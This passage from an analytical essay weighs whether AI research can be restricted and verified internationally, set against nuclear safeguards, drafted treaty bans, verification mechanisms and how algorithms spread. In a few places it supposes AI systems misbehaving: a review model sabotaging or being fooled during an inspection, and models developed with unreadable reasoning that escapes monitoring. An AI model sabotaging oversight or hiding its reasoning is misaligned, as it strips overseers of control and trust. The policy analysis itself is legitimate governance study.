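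In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 in 191 states, with nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The agency aims to detect within a month if a country diverts a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, according to its report on Iran (IAEA, 2025). That quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly what a first bomb might need.

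No international body does anything similar for nuclear engineers. They change employers, retire and move abroad without telling the IAEA, and universities around the world teach nuclear physics. National weapons programs monitor their own staff closely, but internationally, governments track fissile material far more than they track the people who know how to use it. People who make the argument about AI often overlook this fact, which considerably weakens premise 2. If the world has limited the spread of nuclear weapons without monitoring most nuclear engineers, then being unable to monitor most AI researchers does not by itself show that control will fail.

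Safeguards also have serious limits. In 2024 the IAEA could draw conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. It could conclude that *all* nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the states with the strongest inspection agreements. That conclusion requires confidence that a country has no hidden stock. For most of the others, the IAEA could vouch only for the material they had declared.

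Inspectors also need access. Iran has kept them out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, so the International Atomic Energy Agency could draw no conclusion for that year about material it could not verify, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). By the agency's measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In November 2026 inspectors still had not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency at least knew how many kilograms it had lost track of, but nobody could produce a similar figure for knowledge.

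### Where AI differs

The most obvious difference is that governments develop and maintain nuclear weapons and keep them "under lock and key," while private companies lead in AI (McNamara, 2024, *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*). In 2023, companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). A weapons laboratory can require employees to hold a clearance because nobody else in the country offers the same job. A government that wanted to vet AI researchers would have to impose the requirement on private companies. Many of these companies' researchers are foreign citizens, who generally can't get a Q clearance, and researchers who disliked the rules could look for well-paid work abroad.

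AI also has enormous civilian value, which critics of the analogy emphasize. Klyman and Piliero argue that peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are clearly separated. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so it can agree by treaty to do neither. They are right that AI has no such separation, since the same system that helps chemists find drugs might help a terrorist make a nerve agent. But the separation in nuclear technology is less clear than they suggest. Khan stole his centrifuge designs from a supplier to the power industry, and the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb. Inspectors deal with this by measuring how far a country has enriched its uranium and how much it has, but they have no equally simple measurement for an AI model.

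On controlling information, the comparison clearly favors the critics. AI researchers have published much of what they know, and no born-secret rule applies to their work. More importantly, a finished AI model is itself information, so anyone who obtains its parameters can copy them at almost no cost, whereas a country that buys or steals a bomb has only one bomb. Klyman and Piliero note that very little can stop a model's spread once its developer has openly released it, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further.

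Tacit knowledge about managing giant training runs gives some protection in AI as well, but it may not last as long as in weapons work. A weapons designer gets few or no chances to test a design, while an AI researcher can run a small experiment in minutes. People without the practical skill can therefore learn much of it by trial and error, at least at the scale their chips allow.

The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons is strongest for physical inputs, because both technologies need some that few can supply. Klyman and Piliero grant this, though they reject most of the analogy, and estimate that the United States and China together account for more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. The costs are also similar. At Scher and colleagues' prices, the 29,000 H100s for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $900 million, somewhat more than the Livermore estimate for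 a plant to make bomb material. But AI needs no rare material, chips give off no telltale radiation, and factories make advanced chips in very large numbers for ordinary business use. Even so, a regime for AI might monitor chips as the IAEA monitors uranium, and leave most researchers alone.

The comparison between uranium and chips is imperfect, because a chip needs no physical change to go from permitted to forbidden work. Uranium for a power station must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb, which takes time and equipment that inspectors can look for. An owner of 29,000 chips could stop serving customers in the evening and start an illegal training run the next morning. Counting chips would show how much forbidden training a country could do, but inspectors would also need a way to tell what the chips were being used for.

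*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers how inspectors might check compliance with limits on AI training. A large training cluster is hard to hide because it draws a lot of power and needs cooling. In this it resembles a missile silo, which satellites can see. But like a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, a cluster has many uses. The same one may run commercial products, permitted research and intelligence work. To check that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, inspectors might need to see how the operator connects its chips, how heavily it uses them and what they are computing. That could reveal trade and military secrets, and better analysis of the data would reveal more. Daley hopes that technical methods can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, but says that whether this would work against a national government is conjecture.

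He also draws a lesson from the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept rather than on seismology, and the final treaty left out underground tests. The two sides of an AI agreement would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Daley suggests that they might start with advance notice of large training runs, which would reduce the risk of surprise without stopping anyone from training.

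McNamara thinks the nuclear record offers lessons beyond inspections. Treaties helped create a taboo around nuclear weapons, scientists who understood the danger helped design the controls, and rivals who distrusted each other still agreed to reciprocal cuts. None of this requires a government to watch individual engineers. McNamara concedes that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than nuclear scientists in government programs did, which could make their advice less trustworthy. Klyman and Piliero would go further than McNamara and concentrate on norms for how countries use AI. Such norms may limit some harms but would do little to prevent or delay AGI.

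Nuclear inspectors also have a fixed target. The IAEA has used the same 25-kilogram figure for decades because new research doesn't reduce the amount of uranium needed for a chain reaction. But research does reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability, which is the worry behind premise 4. Daley points out that a model can also gain abilities without a new training run if its operator lets it use more compute on each problem.

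## Whether AI research can be restricted and monitored

A regime that limits only the size of training runs has to keep lowering its limits as methods improve. Some proposals would therefore also restrict the research that improves the methods. To enforce such a rule, governments would have to monitor AI researchers, which they can't do according to premise 2.

The most detailed plan for restricting and monitoring AI research is in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary because AI would otherwise keep improving, even with only the chips the agreement permits.

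### The draft ban on research

Article VIII of the agreement covers research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would make models much more capable or sharply reduce the compute needed
- methods for training models outside monitored facilities or for getting around the compute thresholds
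- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Scher and colleagues call all of this restricted research. An international office, the Research Controls division, would decide which of it could continue under monitoring (controlled research) and which would be banned (prohibited research). Governments would also have to stop people from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

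The draft would not restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling and robots for specific tasks. But the division could extend the ban beyond today's machine learning to brain-inspired AI or any other approach that began to look like a route to superintelligence. In an emergency, the head of the international body could immediately change what the ban covers, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the agreement's Executive Council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China.

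Under Article IX, each country would assign an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, tell them what the law forbids, and punish violations. The agency would also run a secure channel for reporting prohibited discoveries made by accident.

American and Chinese officials would also interview people, including each other's researchers, who had worked on restricted topics or now worked close to them. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Officials would also track where these people worked. Auditors from the two countries would sit inside organizations whose permitted work is hard to tell apart from prohibited research.

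Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for tracking employment, the Moscow center that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work. The center knew what the scientists were supposed to be doing because it was paying them. A ban on AI research would put many highly paid people out of work, and the draft's notes suggest incentives for them as well as penalties.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Only two, both co-written by Scher, included monitoring where researchers work. Five included protection for whistleblowers, and four included interviews or other human intelligence.

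### Three kinds of violator and 28 mechanisms

In a later paper on verifying research restrictions, Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with excellent security and hidden data centers. A known company might break the rules, although Scher expects such companies to generally obey the law. Academics or poorly funded researchers might continue out of conviction. Scher expects any progress by this last group to be slow or to come from an entirely new approach to AI.

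Inspectors know where to find an established company and can demand access to it. With the other two, most of the difficulty lies in learning that they exist. Scher's catalog of 28 mechanisms reflects this, since it groups them by what they target:

| Target | Mechanisms |
| --- | --- |
| Secret projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known high-risk targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants and inspections; public insistence on compliance by leaders; lie detection; sting operations |
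| Known high-risk organizations (12) | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; employee-monitoring software; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; compliance statements from several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; record-keeping; tests of models for unexplained gains; controlled workplaces |
| Declared chips (5) | Review of training runs for new methods; monitoring of what people ask models to do; review of training data; monitoring for forbidden experiments; limiting chips to approved models |
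| Spread of dangerous resources (3) | Preventing the development of AI systems that can do AI research; preventing their spread; securing algorithms and data |

Scher says that five of these, including all three in the last group, are not verification in the usual sense. Some of the others don't exist yet in a usable form.

### How six of the checks would work

Whistleblower rewards are well tested in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report violations 10–30% of the penalties it collects as a result, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would add anonymous reporting channels and asylum for informants and their families.

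Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that such programs depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. Suppose that each member of a project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one member reports it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, in a project of 200 people, but only 18% in a project of 20. Frontier projects have usually been large. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 for the first Gemini. These lists probably omit many people who could report a violation, such as those who build and maintain the data centers.

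A government can choose loyal people for a secret project and watch them closely, which would lower the 1%. It also wouldn't pay penalties that could fund rewards. Other countries would have to fund them, and Scher and colleagues worry that this would look like paying citizens to betray their own state. Rewards should therefore work best against companies, fairly well against large state projects, and hardly at all against a researcher working alone.

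Interviews are also an established inspection practice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. For AI, inspectors would ask former frontier researchers about their current work and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate interviews as highly feasible within a year and suggest holding them in neutral places and guaranteeing the researchers' safety.

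Interviews could expose a company whose employees contradict one another. They might also lead inspectors to a state project if several well-known researchers had taken jobs that made little sense. But they won't reveal anyone inspectors don't think to question, and colleagues can agree on a story. Scher would fund research into better lie detection to catch such stories, although scientists have not established that polygraphs reliably screen people. Baker and colleagues refuse to recommend this research because the results would be so easy to abuse.

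Challenge inspections come from the same convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The other member has no right to refuse. No country has used this power. Under the draft AI agreement, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Challenge inspections are one of the few tools that could confirm the existence of a secret state project, but only if someone already suspects a particular place.

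A serious weakness of the draft is that a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The chemical weapons treaty gives no single country that veto. Using the veto would at least look suspicious, and Baker and colleagues suggest that other parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

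Resident auditors are routine in other dangerous industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at a company like OpenAI or DeepSeek could talk to staff and check that a team supposedly working on products was not developing new training methods. Auditors would make it hard for a known company to run a large forbidden project, but would not affect projects elsewhere. Companies would also have to trust them with trade secrets.

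AI-assisted code review could reduce that last problem. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report to inspectors only what was relevant to compliance. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security holes. According to Scher, outsiders would need proof that the system had reviewed everything it should have, and the system would have to be competent, hard to fool and unlikely to sabotage the inspection. Like auditing, this method would catch violations only in organizations that have let inspectors in.

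Review before publication has the longest legal history. Besides the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons designs, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government stop the publication of patent applications that affect national security. Under a similar rule, AI researchers would submit their results to the authorities before publishing, perhaps with automated screening to make review faster. This would mostly catch honest researchers who broke the rules by accident, since anyone who meant to break them wouldn't submit anything. Reviewers would also see results only after the research was finished, though they could still slow the spread of a discovery.

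Of the 28 mechanisms, Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best against secret projects, and automated review to work best for known organizations. Scher also thinks highly of checking training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A violator who discovered a new method on a small hidden cluster could not use it on a large monitored one without revealing it. So a government that failed to stop the research might still stop people from applying it at scale, as long as the large clusters were monitored.

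### How many researchers would stop

Most researchers would not need monitoring if they obeyed the law. Scher informally estimates that criminalization would reduce total effort on frontier AI research to about 1–10% of its earlier level.

No data on AI researchers support this figure. Scher reasons that people and companies usually comply with legal prohibitions, partly because they fear penalties, and that investors would withdraw from an illegal field. Scher cites only one source for this, the criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on criminal deterrence. Scher calls the estimate speculative and sensitive to how credible enforcement is.

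Nagin found much more consistent evidence that a high chance of getting caught deters crime than that severe sentences do. If nobody can detect small projects, the threat of prison will do less to deter them, however long the sentence. But most frontier research takes place in a few companies that can't hide and that need outside money, and those companies would probably stop. That alone makes a fall to around 10% seem plausible. A fall to 1% would require governments to deter most of the remaining researchers too.

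Under Cotra's formula, cutting both research labor and experimental compute to 10% would slow the discovery of new methods to 10% of its previous pace, so a year's progress would take a decade. The delay would be long but not permanent. It would be shorter if the people who continued were unusually good or well equipped, as the staff of a secret state project might be.

### Drawing the line

Inspectors would have to predict which discoveries will advance AI, the problem McGinnis raises. Scher's paper on verification leaves open where to draw the line between permitted and forbidden research, but its mechanisms depend on that line. For example, an AI reviewer can't flag forbidden code unless someone has specified what is forbidden.

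The draft agreement does not settle this either. Scher and colleagues say they want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, and Article VIII covers only training methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" reduce compute. But they write in their notes that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. Someone who finds a slightly better optimizer while training a model to read X-rays would not violate Article VIII as worded, but might violate the broader ban, since the optimizer may also work on language.

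Under the proposal, the Research Controls division would decide doubtful cases and update its rules. Researchers could register their plans and learn whether a project was allowed before starting it, much as American doctors must get approval for experiments on people. This would help people who wanted to comply and leave deliberate violators with fewer excuses. It wouldn't make the effects of research easier to predict, which Scher accepts is inherently difficult. Officials would probably forbid too much in the core of machine learning and miss some important work outside it. A regime that aims only to delay AGI could tolerate those misses more easily than one that aims to prevent it.

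### Small experiments

Much AI research needs so little hardware that inspectors would have trouble finding it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 improvements to pretraining, the main stage of training, used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute it took to develop each one. Even a limit of eight H100s, or of the total compute used to train GPT-2, would still have allowed about half of them. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from experiments on a single machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

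Scher considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

But Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale, so these improvements took more compute than the figures show. Among improvements that needed more than negligible compute, the amount required also rose about 2.5 times a year. If such trends continued, the typical new method in 2028 would take hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s to develop. However, these trends come from researchers who had plenty of chips. Under a ban, they would probably turn to ideas they could test with little compute, as Barnett acknowledges.

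Large secret training runs are a more promising target. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year in the United States would have a 95% chance of finding part of a run dispersed over many small sites. Inspectors need to find only one of those sites, an advantage they don't have against a researcher whose experiments all fit on one machine.

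A research ban would therefore not stop many small experiments. Its effect would come from removing the companies, salaries, conferences and large-scale tests that turn such experiments into better frontier models. Barnett, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and would need to be combined with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

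### Speech and privacy

In the United States, a research ban would face a serious constitutional challenge. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning that the government forbids speech before it is published. American courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

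The court in the *Progressive* case accepted that argument about the hydrogen bomb, whose destructive power nobody doubted. Mark and Scher point out that AI has not yet demonstrated anything comparable and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction. They expect academic research to have strong protection and commercial research perhaps somewhat less. Article VIII would conflict with these protections because it forbids teaching and publishing as well as experiments. This pessimistic reading of the law deserves some weight because Scher himself wants a halt.

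Licensing would be safer in court than a ban on research. Mark and Scher think judges would probably let the government require approval before a company trains or releases a model. The law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal to the courts, and the government would have to justify each refusal. So American law makes it much easier to regulate a few developers than to silence thousands of researchers. China's government faces no comparable obstacle in its courts, so a research ban might be harder to pass in the United States than in China, even though outsiders could check compliance more easily in the United States.

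Monitoring would also intrude on the lives of people who had done nothing wrong. Under Article IX, officials could interview and track someone just for having worked on a topic before it became illegal. Scher's catalog goes further, with monitoring software on work devices and secure offices where staff can't bring their own phones. Intelligence agency employees accept such conditions when they take the job, but most AI researchers haven't agreed to anything similar. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

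Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever built a controllable superintelligence could gain unrivaled power, and as few as one to ten people might control it. They would limit abuse by defining the authorities' powers narrowly, sharing control among countries and requiring transparency. This reply persuades only people who already think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a ban. Baker and colleagues offer a more modest compromise, which would confine verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months and limit interviews to a narrow list of agreed questions. That would protect most researchers' privacy but ignore small experiments.

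### States that protect their own projects

Domestic police can enforce a ban against companies and academics, but they won't enforce it against their own government's secret project. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposed treaty, Scher (2025) described the worry that the United States and China might each set aside some chips and recruit a few top scientists before inspections began. Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the remedies as a "kitchen sink approach", with no assurance that it would work.

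The main remedy is for rivals to spy on each other. The draft agreement provides for separate American and Chinese verification efforts, and it forbids governments to interfere with each other's satellites and other monitoring systems. Cold War arms control treaties had similar rules. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than its own inspectors. Spies have less to look for in AI research, however, because only chips and data centers have much of a physical presence. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large project, but not necessarily a few researchers trying a different approach to AI on ordinary hardware.

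Premise 2 therefore holds for some people but not others. Governments could monitor the staff of known AI companies about as closely as they monitor nuclear weapons engineers, if they had the legal power and accepted the loss of liberty. They could probably detect a rival's project with hundreds of staff, though not with certainty. They could not reliably find small groups, with or without government protection.

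### When AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that research needs many people. Interviews, rewards and employment records become much less useful if a dozen trusted staff can direct thousands of copies of an AI system. Baker and colleagues expect that some people will still be involved, such as managers and the workers who build and maintain data centers, and any of them could report a violation. They also raise the possibility of training AI systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. Someone could remove that training, but this would involve another person who might report the violation.

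Scher proposes monitoring what people ask models to do, as well as preventing the development and spread of AI systems that can do AI research. Companies already screen requests for help with weapons. Monitoring would require reading ordinary users' requests, though automated filters could do most of this. It would also work only for models running on chips that inspectors know about.

It may already be too late to prevent the creation of models that can do AI research. When Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement in 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence through their own research, so they concentrated on stopping new training. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. An agreement signed now would have to control the use of existing models as well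 as the training of new ones, which Scher thinks would be much harder to verify. If a secret project runs such a model in a data center that inspectors don't know about, checks on researchers won't reveal what the model is doing.

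## How algorithmic knowledge spreads

Premise 3 is that what AI researchers learn spreads and that nobody can take it back. The second part is true of anything posted on the internet. How well the first part holds depends on whether the knowledge is an idea, a recipe detailed enough to follow, a finished model, or the skill of the people who built one, since some of these spread much faster than others.

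### Papers, code and released models

Papers spread ideas and sometimes detailed methods. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic later built their models on it. Muon, a training algorithm, went from a speed contest to use in Kimi K2 in nine months. Leading companies can also learn from their competitors' papers. DeepSeek published GRPO, a cheaper way of training models by trial and error, and any American company could read the paper. Code is more useful than a paper alone because it shows the many small choices that papers leave out.

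An open-weight release gives people a finished model without the full method for building it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release its 2.8 trillion parameters on July 27. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding. Anyone can run and adapt a downloaded model, although holding K3 in memory would take about 35 H100s at one byte per parameter. But the parameters don't show what data Moonshot used or which experiments failed, so people don't learn how to build K3's successor by downloading them.

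A released model can still be dangerous when used by people who don't know how to build one. *Open-weight models*, a collection of reports by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

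### Job changes, theft and rediscovery

Researchers who change employers bring their skills and their memory of what worked and what failed. In 2025 Meta recruited heavily from OpenAI, Google and other rivals. Its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored about as high on Epoch AI's index of general capability as a Claude model released two months earlier. Meta also had enormous amounts of compute, so hiring alone doesn't explain the score.

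Pay tends to draw researchers toward the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. So job changes probably spread more skill among the leading American companies than from them to China.

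People who steal AI secrets mostly take documents. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers while secretly working on a technology business in China. Such files are less useful to a company without similar chips and engineers who understand them. Stolen model parameters would be more immediately useful, since the thief could run the model. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) urge governments to keep the parameters of the most advanced models away from terrorists and small hostile states.

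When a company shows that something is possible, others learn that the effort is worthwhile, even if nobody tells them how it was done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Several other developers built their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

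Restricting publication is not enough to prevent rediscovery, because a product launch can prompt it. If a government banned every paper about a new kind of model but let the developer sell the model, competitors would still learn that the approach worked.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, transfers abilities without revealing how the original developer achieved them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. None of the three had publicly responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

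Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens of training data, while developers can distill DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion. The results depend heavily on the size of the student model. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 33.8%. The smallest model came much closer to R1 on a set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 83.9% to R1's 97.3%. Distillation therefore seems to transfer narrow skills more easily than broad ability.

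Epoch AI thinks that distillation could save a follower several times as much compute as it uses, though probably not ten times, and calls the evidence patchy. A leading company can also keep its best model private or sell it only to selected customers, which cuts followers off from the outputs they would train on. Followers also still have to learn to do large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and improves from its own successes and mistakes, because copying another model's answers is a poor substitute.

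### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI has published most of the estimates of how long followers take to catch up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) has assessed Chinese models, and the UK AI Security Institute has estimated how far open-weight models trail at hacking, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

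| Who trails whom | Period or date of estimate | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, general capability (Epoch AI) | January 2023–October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| The same (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| The same, by the UK institute (The Decoder) | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in early 2025 |
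| Chinese models behind American ones, general capability (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 behind American models (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Models that fit on a consumer graphics card behind the frontier (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | A year or less |

Epoch AI's general estimates use an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of resamplings of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the lag for 2026 rose from four months to six.

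The average lag is longer for Chinese models than for open-weight models, even though many of the best open-weight models now come from China. This is partly because the Chinese average includes 2023 and 2024, when Meta's Llama models were among the best open-weight models.

These figures probably all understate the distance to the frontier. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimize more aggressively for public tests. The index also omits models that companies have not released or that have too few public scores. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and comparisons based on release dates miss that gap. Even after the announcement, only selected organizations could use the model.

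The estimated gap between Chinese and American models depends on how it is measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind American models on an index that gives 58% of its weight to AI agents and short coding problems. On Epoch AI's index, which also accounts for how hard each benchmark is, K3 was roughly four to five months behind. Both figures measure the time since American models first matched K3's level. To estimate how long Chinese developers will need to match the best American model, scaling01 extended past trends and projected that they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its announcement, with a likely range of about nine to fourteen months.

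A gap in scores can be even more misleading than a gap in months, because a few points near the top of a benchmark can take a long time to gain. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at around 3%, the smallest on record. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports tests by British and American officials, found K3's hacking skills significantly below those of the best recent models.

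Even with these corrections, the followers are probably less than a year and a half behind, whereas the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years. How large that gap is in capability depends on how fast the leading models improve. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every four months, a model seven months ahead can complete tasks more than three times as long. A rule that slowed the leaders would shrink this difference in capability, but it would also let the followers catch up sooner.

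These lags don't directly measure how fast algorithms spread, because followers also have fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Even if every American method became public at once, a follower would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. Followers also make their own discoveries, which shorten the lag even when nothing has leaked.

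### What slows the spread

Leading companies disclose much less about their research than they did when Google published the transformer. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. In 2025 Google DeepMind reportedly began to delay some papers on generative AI by six months. Some companies have also become more hesitant to release model parameters. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward" in 2024, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly planning a closed model, with open versions to follow "eventually." Alibaba has also shown signs of moving toward closed models.

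This secrecy delays competitors without stopping them. OpenAI said little about how it trained o1 and hid the model's full reasoning from users, but rivals produced similar models within months. They still had to work out the method for themselves, which takes compute. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. This is fairly good evidence that working recipes don't spread freely, since a company that already had one would need far fewer experiments.

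Some advances are also hard to transfer to another company. An engineer can explain a new optimizer from memory at a new job in an afternoon. But a library of many thousands of training tasks, each with an automatic way to check the answer, is too large to memorize, and a rival would need time and money to rebuild it. Software designed together with a particular chip may be of little use on different hardware. Other methods help only at scale, so a small company that learns about them may gain almost nothing. The transformer saves more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

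### The dispute over public algorithms

If algorithms will spread anyway, a government could stop trying to contain them. *AI 2040*, a scenario also called Plan A, takes this approach. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, released it on July 9, 2026. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They control AI chips, limit how fast companies may improve their algorithms, and require almost all frontier research to be public.

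Under the most open version in the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, everyone could see code, experiments and training runs almost immediately. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centers and study the newest models there. Parameters and some of the training data would stay secret. To protect them, the data centers would limit outgoing data to about a megabyte per second. At one byte per parameter, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about a month, even for a thief who used the whole connection. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would also ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030.

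Part of the case for this is that secrecy would largely fail. The transparency plan gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share leaked |
| --- | --- |
| Nearly all research is public | 67% |
| Researchers work inside a guarded site but can leave, and inspectors publish edited reports | 47% |
| Researchers and inspectors live on the site and cannot leave or send information out | 14% |

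The first figure is below 100% because some progress consists of datasets that would stay secret. The second is high because people can memorize algorithms and leave with them. If these guesses are about right, ordinary security would reduce leaks by less than a third, and only something close to confinement would reduce them much further. The project's members say they are not security experts and would welcome better forecasts.

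They also argue that publication would remove much of the reward for racing. A company now has a strong incentive to find a better algorithm before its competitors do. For example, many researchers would like AI models to keep reasoning in readable text so that people can monitor it. A company might still develop a model with unreadable reasoning because it feared a rival would do so first. If all research were public, the company could see that no rival was developing such a model, and it would have to share any advantage it found.

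But the project supports openness mainly to improve regulation. Officials deciding whether a training method is safe currently depend on the companies' employees, who have a conflict of interest. With public research, outside scientists could check the companies' safety claims, courts could review the officials' decisions, and many more people could look for violations in the records. The project concedes that hidden projects would benefit from the published algorithms, but it considers bad regulation the greater danger. It also expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to object.

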